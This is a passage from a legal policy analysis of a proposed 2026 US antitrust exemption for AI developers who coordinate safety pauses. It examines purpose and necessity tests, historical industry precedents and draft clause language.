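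### From protecting the talks to protecting the agreement

The June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives covered less. It let companies "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate strategies for delaying or limiting AI. If two developers met, compared their release plans and agreed to wait 60 days, the draft clearly protected the meeting, but it was much less clear that it protected the promise to wait, which a court would call an output restriction.

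The companies could have argued that protection for coordinating a delay must include the delay itself. The draft also required them to notify the government of "the proposed coordinated delay or limitation", which would make little sense if carrying out the proposal were illegal. But a judge who read the exemption narrowly could have held that it protected only the discussion and left the agreement subject to ordinary antitrust law. Cautious lawyers would have worried about this, because the discussion would have been evidence of the agreement.

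In July the sponsors resolved the doubt by protecting companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements". This is the most important difference between the two texts, because an exemption that let rivals plan a pause but not carry it out would have exposed any company that relied on it to antitrust liability once it paused.

The sponsors also removed the June draft's phrase "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts," which was vague but would have let an agency object that a pause was too long or too expensive for customers. The July text therefore protects the riskiest agreements more strongly and gives the government fewer grounds to stop them. The sponsors could have replaced the phrase with definite limits on the agreement.

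### Why developers might need to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back.

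In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused. Anthropic has since said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Companies can sometimes pause on their own, however. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. This weakens the claim that competition makes every pause impossible, but it is weak evidence about long pauses, since a company can tolerate a short interruption after a public failure more easily than six months of falling behind.

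The statement is also weaker evidence for a private exemption than for government action. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts say laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that many signatories wanted to be able to pause later rather than a pause now.

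Government testing offers a more concrete reason for an exemption. According to a Law Reform Institute article in Just Security, a recent executive order asked developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release, and officials had earlier considered 90 days. The review is voluntary, so if one developer gives the government 90 days and its rival gives 30, the rival gets two extra months to win customers. Both might be willing to give 90 days if each knew the other would. They might also agree to let officials test models earlier, since the Hugging Face break-in happened before release.

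An opponent can reply that officials who want 90 days should make that a legal requirement, since companies that obey a legal duty need no exemption. The government has already held models back without any agreement between companies. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market for 18 days, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Supporters can answer that the administration took these steps with few rules and little transparency, as Nolan reports, and that an exemption would let companies act while Congress has yet to pass a general law on AI safety.

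The Law Reform Institute paper also proposes protecting joint staged releases, in which every developer first releases to a few trusted partners, as a defence against distillation. Since some distillation may be unavoidable, the realistic goal is to delay it. A few extra months would let defenders use the model to repair software before hostile states obtained the same capabilities.

The trusted partners would also get those months of access before their competitors. A bank with early access could fix its systems and improve its services while a smaller bank waited. If the developers chose the partners jointly, they would be deciding together which customers could buy. They could instead agree only on the length of the restricted stage, and each developer could choose partners by its own published criteria. Some excluded customers would still be dissatisfied, but a customer that one developer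 refused could apply to another.

### How a pause can protect the companies that agree to it

Andrew Ferguson called competition between AI developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models appearing almost weekly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Each release pressures rivals to cut prices or improve their own products. If the leading developers paused together, that pressure would ease, and they could keep selling their existing models while spending less on replacing them.

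The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI developer, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" could not write the rules from behind an antitrust waiver. FTC chair Ferguson grew more suspicious because the large companies were also asking for new regulation, which could keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones stop competing with each other.

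Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on this in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Many wanted agency guidance instead. One warned of a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and published their answers without names, so the answers are informed opinions and not a survey of the profession. Guidance also suits information sharing much better than pauses, because it does not stop customers from suing.

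Supporters can reply that a pause is an unlikely way to make money, since Anthropic has offered to stop work on the products that matter most to its business. Unlike members of an ordinary cartel, the companies would also leave any developer outside the agreement free to keep working and take their customers.

That reply holds only if outsiders can catch up. Over several years they might, but a start-up that lacks the chips and staff to build a leading model in June will probably still lack them in September, so the participants keep their customers and lose little ground. If outsiders can catch up quickly, the pause achieves less for safety, because someone else will soon build the same dangerous model. An effective pause, like an effective cartel, therefore has to include almost every company able to build such a model.

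The exemption therefore cannot depend on how many competitors remain outside the agreement. A better protection is to limit the agreement to a short period and bar its members from acting against outsiders, particularly by asking a chip supplier to cut off a company that refuses to join.

### Carmakers and washing machines

Other industries have also made joint promises about safer or cleaner products. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents without charge and, according to the government, to install new equipment only on dates they chose together.

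The government said that in 1961 the carmakers delayed the use outside California of a device that returned fumes to the engine, although they could have installed it nationwide a year earlier. It said that in 1964 they agreed not to install exhaust controls in California before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers had to install controls on their 1966 models.

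The carmakers denied the charges and settled without a trial, so the allegations were never proven. The consent decree, a court-approved, enforceable settlement, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license certain patents without charge. The case still shows why a court might distrust a technical programme with a public purpose. Sharing patents could have spread clean technology quickly, but a common installation date meant that no company gained by being first.

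In the European diesel case of 2021, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler admitted taking part in a cartel involving AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks, the distance a car should travel between refills and its average AdBlue consumption. Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel.

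The Commission told the carmakers that some of their joint work was allowed, namely a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and quality standards for the liquid. These helped drivers without determining how well any car cleaned its exhaust.

In both car cases, the carmakers were accused of holding back protective technology, whereas AI developers who delayed deployment would hold back a product until its protections were ready. But if the new model resists misuse better than the one on sale, a pause leaves customers using the less safe model. Such differences exist even within one company's products. In the 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, some OpenAI models helped with dangerous requests much more readily than others did. An exemption should at least exclude agreements to delay security fixes and better safeguards for existing products.

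The best precedent for a beneficial restriction is CECED, a case named after the European association of domestic appliance manufacturers. Its members, who accounted for more than 90% of European washing machine sales, agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient machines, those rated D to G on an energy scale from A to G. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission found that the agreement restricted competition because customers would have fewer machines to choose from and some machines would cost more.

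The Commission nevertheless approved the agreement under a rule that allows a restriction if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, depending on how often they washed and what they paid for power. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society from less pollution would be more than seven times the extra purchase cost. The manufacturers still competed on price, brand and performance. The approval expired at the end of 2001.

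American courts have no comparable power to approve a restriction on output because it benefits society, as *Professional Engineers* made clear, but Congress can create one. The Commission, however, could measure electricity use and knew what washing machines cost. It was also approving the removal of inferior products while better ones stayed on the market, whereas an AI pause would usually hold back the best products. Developers would have to justify a pause with much less evidence about a much larger danger.

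### A hypothetical 90-day delay

Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading AI developers charge businesses $5 per million tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Each developer has finished a successor model that does the same work for $4 per million, and they agree to wait 90 days before releasing any of them. Their customers use 10 trillion tokens a day. If all of that use would have moved to the new models immediately, the delay would cost customers $10 million a day, or $900 million in total.

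Without the agreement, customers would have saved $1 per million tokens. At ten trillion tokens a day, that is $10 million a day, or about $900 million over 90 days.

This assumes that every customer would have switched on the first day. Some would have taken longer, which lowers the real cost. Others would have used more at the lower price or gained from a better model, which raises the cost. If the successors were no cheaper to run, the $900 million would go to the developers as extra profit. A developer could sincerely believe the model was dangerous and still profit greatly from the delay.

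The delay was worthwhile if the loss from a possible disaster, multiplied by the amount the delay reduced its probability, exceeds the cost to customers. If the disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, the delay would have to reduce its probability by 90 percentage points to match that cost. A reduction of 0.9 points would be enough for a $100 billion disaster, and 0.09 points, or roughly one chance in 1,100, for a $1 trillion disaster.

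The same calculation can include deaths. The US Department of Transportation has in recent years valued preventing one death at around $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that value, a delay costing $900 million would have to prevent about 70 deaths on average to break even. A delay that was certain to prevent an accident that would kill 50 people would have a benefit of about $650 million.

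These results bear on how much danger a statute should require. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes draft legislation under which the government could ask a federal judge to block a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Under the 2026 bill, developers could hold back all of their new models without showing that level of risk or going to a judge. A government order overrides an unwilling developer, which is a reason for a higher standard, but in both cases customers are denied models against their will.

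A delay also has to reduce the danger, not just postpone it. If the developers do nothing for 90 days and then release the same models, the same disaster can happen three months later. A delay can help if testers find and fix a flaw, software owners repair the weaknesses the model can exploit, or a hostile state needs longer to copy the model. The companies should therefore have to explain what will happen during the delay and why it will take that long.

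The calculation is also seriously unreliable, because nobody knows the probability of an AI disaster to within a tenth of a percentage point, and a developer that predicts a large enough loss can justify almost any delay. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce contributors objected that weighing competitive harm against other kinds of benefit is outside the antitrust agencies' remit and expertise. A judge working from invented probabilities would do no better. Limits that keep the possible harm low would be easier to enforce, with a separate test for whether the restriction is necessary.

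### Limits to write into the clause

The 2026 bill already requires companies to name the risk. The sponsors could also require the notice to identify the ability that causes concern and the models that have it. A notice citing "cyberattacks" could justify holding back almost any model that writes software. If the notice instead cited "breaking into a hospital network without human help," a court could later check that claim against the companies' test results.

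The clause should also require a trigger, an observable event that allows the restriction to begin. The trigger could be a model failing a test that the companies published beforehand, or an incident revealing a new danger. Without this requirement, rivals could cite a safety risk to delay a cheaper product that one of them was about to launch. The carmakers' alleged agreements had no such trigger because the companies chose a date. Checkpoints would provide triggers, but unexpected incidents should also qualify because developers cannot write a test for every danger in advance.

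A maximum length would limit the harm if the companies were wrong about the risk. In the hypothetical, each extra day costs customers $10 million, so a 30-day delay costs $300 million and a 90-day delay costs $900 million. Congress could allow 90 days for a deployment delay, the longest review that officials reportedly considered, and require a new notice with new evidence for any extension. A pause in training may need longer, because safety research takes time. Compute limits have the greatest need for an expiry date. Chips and training methods change quickly, so a limit that restrains only the most powerful models this year might restrain ordinary ones two years later.

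The companies should also state a condition that would end the restriction early if the danger passes. The best condition will depend on the risk. If the problem is a flaw in each model, each developer should be free to resume as soon as its own model is safe. This gives it a reason to solve the problem before its rivals do, which the carmakers would have lost by agreeing on a common date. If the purpose is to prevent distillation, the developers should agree on a common end date at the start, because a hostile laboratory needs access to only one model.

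Equal effect on members is harder to achieve. Suppose one developer has a finished model and its rival needs another four months. If both promise to release nothing for 90 days, the first loses 90 days of sales and the second loses nothing. Starting the 90 days when each model is finished would bring them closer to equal treatment. A court should be suspicious of a compute limit set just above what one member already uses and far below what another has planned. The statute could require the same rule for every member and forbid payments between them, since a company that pays a rival to stay out of the market is buying protection from competition.

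Members also need the freedom to leave. If a developer comes to believe that the danger has passed, or that the others are using the pause to protect their sales, it should be able to release its model after short notice. A penalty for leaving would turn a joint precaution into an obligation not to compete. But the freedom to leave makes every agreement fragile. In the hypothetical, all the developers would know that the first to leave could offer customers a 20% lower price while its rivals were still waiting.

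Felstead lists consequences for defection among the features that could make a pause effective, so a drafter who forbids them gives up some safety. A notice period of perhaps two weeks would at least give the remaining members time to reconsider and allow the Justice Department to warn other agencies that a dangerous model was about to appear. If the danger were serious enough that nobody should be free to leave, the government should impose the restriction itself, as the draft law that CNA describes would allow.

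## Tests of purpose, necessity and least restrictive means

Time limits and exit rights reduce the damage a joint delay can do, but they do not help a court decide whether the companies should have made the agreement at all. A drafter can address that question with a test of purpose, necessity or least restrictive means, or some combination of these.

Suppose two developers discover that their new models can break into hospital networks, and agree not to sell them for 90 days. Under a purpose test, a court asks whether they agreed in order to protect hospitals or to avoid competing on price. Under a necessity test, it asks whether they needed an agreement, or whether each could have held back or repaired its own model independently. Under a least-restrictive-means test, it compares their agreement with milder ones, such as an agreement to sell the models with the hacking abilities disabled.

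The parties' motives do not show whether a delay is necessary or would save lives. The sponsors of the 2026 bill nevertheless rely almost entirely on a test of purpose.

### What "exclusive purpose" means in the bill

Under the U.S. Senate text, companies act for an exclusive purpose if "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action serves other purposes. The sponsors gave no percentage for "insubstantial," but two security engineers who discuss a stolen model for an hour and a product launch for a minute would probably keep their protection.

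Their wording closely resembles a tax rule for charities. American charities must operate "exclusively" for charitable purposes, and under a Treasury regulation they fail this test if more than an insubstantial part of their activities serves another purpose. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), a group that taught the public about fraud claimed a tax exemption as an educational body, but it also wanted to make honest business more profitable. The Supreme Court held that a single non-educational purpose, "if substantial in nature", destroyed the exemption, however important the educational work was. If judges read the 2026 bill the same way, a developer with a substantial commercial motive would lose its protection even if it cared more about safety.

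The bill's text also allows a more lenient reading, because it refers to parts of "the relevant action" and not to motives. On that reading, a judge would examine each term of the agreement. If companies agreed to delay models capable of hacking and to stay out of each other's sales territories, the second promise would serve another purpose. An agreement only to delay the models would have no such part, even if one company welcomed the break. The sponsors could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

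The June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives measured purpose by "the use of the information or assistance". A court would have examined what happened to the information after the exchange, which companies can document with access logs. But the draft did not limit the test to a company's own use, so a developer that sent an honest warning might have lost its exemption if a rival's sales team misused the warning. In July the sponsors applied the purpose test to the action itself and kept use as a separate condition for the recipient.

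Earlier texts did not contain the word "exclusive". The 2015 Act protects sharing "for cybersecurity purposes", and the Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft, which Felstead quotes, covered exchanges "for the purpose of" dealing with a risk. A stricter test makes more sense in the 2026 bill because that bill also protects agreements to hold back products.

### Proving purpose and good faith

Under the bill's affirmative defence, the plaintiff must prove the violation but does not have to show a bad motive. The company must prove its good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that both are more likely than not, so the defence fails if the evidence is evenly balanced.

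Proof of purpose usually comes late in a case. A judge can dismiss a weak lawsuit before the parties exchange documents, but can rarely decide a question of motive without emails, board minutes and testimony. A company might therefore pay for years of litigation even if it wins. The 2015 Act gives companies more help by requiring courts to "promptly" dismiss suits over properly shared cyber threat indicators.

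A company that narrowly fails to prove its purpose is subject to ordinary antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that a safety justification is unlikely to make a plain output restriction lawful under that law. Each member of an illegal agreement can also owe all of the plaintiffs' tripled losses, and under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a member that pays cannot make the others contribute.

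An honest company may therefore lose its protection because of a partner's motives. Suppose two developers agree to a pause, and emails later show that one joined only to protect its sales. The bill's burden clause refers to "the entity's actions", which suggests that a court should judge each company separately. But the clause on delays protects "2 or more" entities that agree for the exclusive purpose of reducing risk, and here only one had that purpose. The sponsors could amend the bill to say that one member's bad faith does not remove another's protection.

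The bill does not define good faith. The term appears in the clause on sharing information but not the one on delays, although the burden clause requires companies to prove good faith in either case. If good faith means only honesty, a chief executive who sincerely believes that every new model threatens humanity could join a pause without any evidence. If it also requires reasonable grounds, the company would need test results or similar evidence.

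The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 uses a reasonableness standard to protect doctors from damages when they discipline a colleague, though the government can still sue. The reviewers often compete with the doctor under review, so they may gain patients if he loses his hospital privileges. The Act requires a fair procedure and a "reasonable belief" that the action would further good care, but it does not require pure motives. Courts presume that the reviewers met the standard unless the plaintiff proves otherwise, and federal appeals courts have generally treated evidence of personal hostility as irrelevant.

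The same standard would suit AI developers who warn each other about flaws. The presumption would be too generous to developers who jointly delay a product, because customers who go without the product seldom have the test results they would need to rebut the presumption.

### Companies that gain from a pause

According to Felstead, Anthropic warned in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Joint restrictions also change companies' relative positions, since a delay helps those that are behind and a training pause helps the leader. In almost any such agreement, at least one company will therefore have a commercial reason to want the restriction, even if it also fears the models.

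Critics of an exemption, including FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, focus on these gains. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

However, a company can benefit from an agreement without that benefit being its purpose. A baker who reports a real rat infestation in a rival's kitchen may win some of the rival's customers, even if that was not the reason for the report. A court would have to decide whether the company was pursuing the benefit or merely expected it, and whether the agreement passes can depend on how strict the statute is. A drafter could require safety to be a "substantial" purpose (one important reason among others), the "primary" purpose (the main reason) or the "exclusive" purpose.

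Northway and Eastgate are hypothetical companies. Northway has finished a model that can break into hospital networks without human help, and Eastgate will finish a similar one in about three months. They agree not to release such models for 90 days, while software suppliers repair the hospitals' systems. Eastgate's head of safety writes that an early release would endanger patients. The table shows how the three standards would apply to Northway, and to Eastgate under different evidence.

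| Evidence | Substantial purpose | Primary purpose | Exclusive purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northway gives up 90 days of sales and has no commercial reason to agree | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Eastgate's finance chief remarks, after the agreement, that it will help sales | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Eastgate's board approves the delay to protect patients and to catch up with Northway | Passes | Depends on which reason weighed more | Fails if the court weighs motives, may pass if it examines terms |
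| Engineers say repairs need 30 days, and Eastgate insists on 90 in order to catch up | Probably passes | Uncertain | Fails |

A "substantial purpose" test is too weak for a joint delay, since a company could add 60 days for its own benefit and keep its exemption. A "primary purpose" test requires a judge to rank reasons that the people involved may never have ranked. In a 2014 case about whether internal company documents counted as legal advice, the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that finding the one primary purpose "can be an inherently impossible task". A judge would face the same difficulty with Eastgate's board.

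Requiring an "exclusive" safety purpose would deny protection to the extra 60 days, but it would also put Eastgate's protection at risk because its board had two reasons for the delay, even though hospitals needed it. The requirement could also push companies to keep commercial staff out of the discussion or to write less down. A drafter could keep the word "exclusive" and define it by the terms of the agreement. Every term, including the length, would have to serve the named risk, and a company would not lose protection merely because it expected to benefit.

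Even then, the purpose test might let Northway keep its exemption for a delay three times as long as the repairs required. Northway accepted 90 days because Eastgate would not sign for less, and Northway's own motive was still to protect hospitals. At the invented figure of $10 million a day from the earlier example, the extra 60 days would cost customers $600 million. A necessity test would exclude those 60 days from the exemption without an inquiry into Northway's motive.

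### What the bill leaves out

The 2026 bill does not require an agreement to be necessary or to use the least restrictive means. Suppose developers could protect hospitals with a filter that takes a week to build, but out of sincere worry they agree to wait six months instead. They would pass the purpose test. A judge might treat the length of the wait as evidence that safety was not their only reason, but if the judge believed them, the extra time would have no further legal effect.

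The nearest substitute is the injunction clause. The Attorney General can use it if the companies fail to prove their defence or if their conduct is "reasonably likely" to increase covered risks overall. The clause covers only conduct that "violates the antitrust laws", so the government must first show that the conduct would be a violation without the exemption.

The second ground fits Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could "leave everyone less safe" if the least cautious developers catch up. But a court applying this ground compares only safety outcomes, so it could not stop a pause that left the risk unchanged.

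Only the Attorney General, not a customer or a state attorney general, can use this ground. A successful case leads to an order to stop, with no compensation for past losses. The bill also allows the Justice Department to use the companies' notices "solely" for these injunction cases. Read literally, this would prevent prosecutors from using a notice in a criminal case, even if it revealed price-fixing.

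Earlier versions gave the government much more power. The Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft would have protected companies from damages, but the Justice Department and the FTC could have stopped any conduct that would have been illegal without the exemption, and so ended any agreement they considered excessive. Under the June 2026 draft, an agency could have used the word "unreasonably" to argue that the companies had ignored a milder option. When the sponsors deleted that word in July, the government lost its last power to stop a sincere but excessive agreement.

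Law Reform Institute writers argue in Just Security that the bill's safeguards make anticompetitive abuse "highly unlikely". They are probably right about companies that use safety as a pretext, since those companies would have to hand over their emails and persuade a judge. The safeguards do little about honest but overcautious companies, or about a pause that lasts longer than necessary because no party to the agreement has a reason to end it.

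### Laws that require necessity

American law already contains a strict necessity test for agreements between competitors. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, allows the President to ask companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence. Shipping companies, for example, have agreed to supply vessels to the military in an emergency. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims.

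Before an agreement takes effect, the official who will run it must certify in writing that it is "necessary". The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair, must also find in writing that its purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through an agreement with "less anticompetitive effects" or without any agreement. The government publishes the Attorney General's finding, and the agreement expires after five years unless both officials make their findings again.

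A court therefore does not have to work out years later whether the companies had a better option. The companies need to prove only that they followed the section's rules and kept within the approved terms. They lose the defence if the plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. Under the 2026 bill, by contrast, companies need no prior approval but must prove their own purpose afterward.

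A President could argue that a joint delay of dangerous AI models already qualifies under Section 708, because the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. The argument would face resistance because Congress wrote the section to help companies prepare for emergencies and expand production, and a pause would restrict production.

The European Union requires exempt agreements to be necessary but doesn't require advance approval. Article 101 of its main treaty on competition bans agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions, as the washing machine manufacturers' agreement did. One condition is that companies accept no restrictions that are "not indispensable" to the benefits. Under the European Commission's guidance, both the agreement as a whole and each restriction in it must be reasonably necessary.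 Until 2004 companies asked the Commission for an exemption. Now they judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the conditions, and must prove it if challenged.

Whether AI developers would meet this standard depends on the danger. If the aim is to slow distillation by a hostile state, they have a strong argument that they must act together, because a hostile laboratory can copy whichever comparable model remains available. If the danger is a flaw in each company's model, each can usually repair or withhold its model alone, so a joint delay is harder to justify. Competitive pressure may still be a reason for an agreement if waiting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. A plaintiff would reply that OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused or delayed training on their own.

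The possibility of a milder agreement would also count against the developers. Anthropic first released Mythos only to selected partners, so a court might ask why a group of developers had to withhold a similar model from everyone. The developers would need evidence, for example that partners had leaked access or filters had failed in tests.

In 2023 the Commission added a simpler route for standards that make products more sustainable, such as a limit on packaging. It considers such a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

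- The companies develop it openly, and any interested competitor can take part.
- Companies that do not want to adopt it remain free to ignore it.
- Companies that adopt it may set themselves higher standards.
- They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that is "objectively necessary and proportionate".
- Companies that did not help write it can adopt it later on fair terms.
- It does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

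Only the condition on information is a necessity test. An outsider can check most of the others without examining anyone's motives, and a company that fails one can still defend its standard under the ordinary rules. A shared AI test open to all developers could meet conditions like these, but a joint delay by the leading developers almost certainly could not, because they hold far more than 20% of the market and customers would go without a better product. The developers would then have to show that the delay was indispensable, which seems right for such a serious restriction.

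Felstead has proposed something between a purpose test and a necessity test for the United States. He would amend the research statute to allow output restrictions that are "demonstrably linked" to reducing a risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. The companies would have to show a real connection between the restriction and the danger, so a sincere belief would not be enough. But a six-month delay could pass this test even if the flaw took only a week to fix, so Congress would still need to limit how much the companies may restrict.

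### Whether strict tests bring back the uncertainty

Supporters of an exemption want to spare engineers the slow legal review that can deter them from collaborating. According to the Law Reform Institute, start-ups may suffer most because they have fewer resources for legal review.

A necessity test would create more legal risk. A plaintiff's expert could testify that a filter would have worked, the companies' expert could disagree, and a jury with no technical training might decide between them. Companies could face much the same inquiry that courts already conduct under the rule of reason, which would make the exemption nearly useless to them.

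A statute that required companies to use the least restrictive means would be stricter than the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court agreed that antitrust law does not require businesses to use "anything like the least restrictive means" of pursuing legitimate aims. Companies that agreed to a joint delay would still be better off with such a statute if the per se rule would otherwise apply.

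These are good reasons not to apply a necessity test to warnings. An engineer who finds a flaw needs permission to share it the same day, and sharing it usually doesn't harm customers. Joint delays are different, because executives and lawyers negotiate them over days or weeks and the delays harm customers. Companies negotiating a 90-day delay have time to write down which alternatives they considered.

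Congress can also choose a more forgiving version of the test. The European guidance does not require companies to consider hypothetical alternatives, and the Commission intervenes only when it is reasonably clear that there were "realistic and attainable" ones. An American statute could likewise judge companies on what they knew, or should have known, when they agreed. If testers later found that a simple filter would have worked, that discovery alone would not make the delay illegal.

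A necessity test also spares judges from weighing lost competition against other benefits, a task that one of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce contributors considered beyond the antitrust agencies' remit and expertise. The judge accepts the safety aim that Congress has listed and decides only whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved it. The test could therefore allow a delay that is necessary for the safety aim but does more harm than good, so the time limits discussed earlier would still be needed.

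Advance approval under a process like Section 708's would give companies much more certainty, but it is slow. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting in May 2020 on an agreement for distributing medical supplies, and the agreement took effect in August. A company with a dangerous model cannot always wait three months. But officials can work faster. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer antitrust questions about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

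A drafter could therefore let companies start a delay as soon as they give notice, and have the Attorney General decide within 14 days whether it is reasonably necessary. Approval would settle the question of necessity in later lawsuits, provided the companies had disclosed the relevant facts. If the Attorney General refused, the companies would have to end the delay, but would owe nothing for the days it had lasted if they had acted in good faith. The plan's weakness is that it depends on officials who might be too friendly to the companies, or too hostile to one of them.

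Without advance approval, the statute should avoid making companies prove that no better option existed anywhere, since nobody can rule out every possibility. The plaintiff can name a specific alternative, and the companies can then explain why it would have failed. A clause for joint delays and limits might read:

> (a) An agreement to delay or limit artificial intelligence qualifies for the exemption only if, on the facts that the parties knew or should have known when they made it:
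>
> (1) every term of the agreement served to reduce the risk named in the notice;
>
> (2) the parties could not reasonably have achieved that reduction by acting separately; and
>
> (3) no realistic, less restrictive agreement would have reduced the risk to a similar extent.
>
> (b) An agreement does not fail subsection (a) merely because a party expected to benefit commercially from it.
>
> (c) A plaintiff who disputes paragraph (2) or (3) must identify an alternative measure. The party claiming the exemption must then prove that the alternative was not realistic or would have reduced the risk substantially less.

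Under this clause, Northway and Eastgate would both lose protection for the 60 extra days, because a 30-day agreement was available and would have protected the hospitals equally well. If the repairs had needed 90 days, both would keep that protection, regardless of what Eastgate's finance chief had written.

Congress could also limit damages to actual losses for companies that acted in good faith but chose too broad a restriction, as the research statute does for research partners. Companies that used safety as a pretext would still owe triple damages. A general counsel could then approve a reasonable delay without exposing the company to triple damages over an expert's later opinion about a filter, and customers would still recover what an unnecessary delay had cost them.

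## Keeping agreements on price, customers and hiring illegal

Congress can list conduct that the exemption never protects, so that courts need not examine the purpose or necessity of the worst kinds of agreement. The 2026 bill contains such a list, but it is shorter than the one in the 2015 Act, applies to only one of the exemption's two clauses, and does not mention wages or hiring.

### What a list adds to a purpose test

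The two laboratories in Felstead's price-floor example may be sincere about their safety purpose, and under a purpose test a jury might believe them. If the statute instead excludes price-fixing from the exemption, a customer who sues only has to prove that the laboratories agreed on a price. A judge can often decide that from the agreement itself, before either side has spent much on the case.

A list also helps before anyone sues, because any engineer can follow an instruction never to discuss prices with a rival, while few can judge whether a commercial remark is an "insubstantial part" of a meeting.

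The list in the U.S. Senate text covers "price-fixing", "allocating a market between competitors", "monopolizing or attempting to monopolize a market", "boycotting" and "exchanges of price or cost information". It leaves this conduct to ordinary antitrust law and does not itself make any of it illegal. Under that law, price-fixing is illegal per se, but a court might judge an exchange of cost information under the rule of reason.

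Some entries are much clearer than others. A plaintiff who alleges monopolization has to show how much power a company has over a market and how it gained or kept that power, which usually requires economists and takes years. "Boycotting" could describe several developers closing the same criminal's accounts, although hardly anyone would object to the closures.

The entry on cost information may be too broad. Suppose one developer has built a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, and the filter makes each answer 4% more expensive to produce. A rival deciding whether to adopt the filter would want that figure early. Read literally, the list would not protect an engineer who supplied it. Congress handled this better in the research statute, which excludes cost information from protection only if the joint venture does not reasonably require it.

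### Two items missing from the bill's list

The list in the 2015 Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024), has the same entries in the same order, followed by "customer lists, or information regarding future competitive planning". Neither law mentions wages or hiring.

| Conduct | 2015 Act | 2026 bill, clause on sharing | 2026 bill, clause on delays and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
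| Price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotting | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Exchanging price or cost information | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Exchanging customer lists | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exchanging plans for future competition | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Agreeing on wages or hiring | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

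The shorter list was already in the June draft, so the sponsors did not drop the two items at the last minute. When Congress copies an older law but leaves words out, judges often infer that it did so deliberately. A developer sued for sending a rival its customer list could compare the two statutes and argue that Congress chose to allow such sharing.

The developer would still have to prove that it shared the list only for safety. But if a model is dangerous enough, the developer can easily find a safety reason for sharing. One developer might send another the names of all its hospital customers so that they could jointly warn hospitals about a flaw. It might also describe its next three products, because each will be better at hacking than the last. Under the 2015 Act, neither exchange could qualify for the exemption. The Act's words about future planning match a distinction that the U.S.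 Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission drew in 2014 between technical threat data and "business plans".

The sponsors had understandable reasons to omit the two items. A flat ban on sharing customer lists might stop developers from sharing details of accounts they suspect of distillation, and a ban on sharing future plans might prohibit a warning about an unreleased model. But they could have kept both items and written exceptions for those cases. The hospital example needs no exception, because each developer can warn its own customers.

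### Cartel terms inside a joint delay

The sponsors attached the list only to the clause on sharing information and assistance. In the 2015 Act, the list applies to the whole law, and the antitrust exemption begins with an express exception for it.

A supporter of the bill could reply that the second clause covers only agreements to delay or limit AI, so a plain agreement to raise prices falls outside it anyway. That is correct, but the clause also protects "otherwise limiting" the release, use or development of AI, and some familiar cartel terms fit those words:

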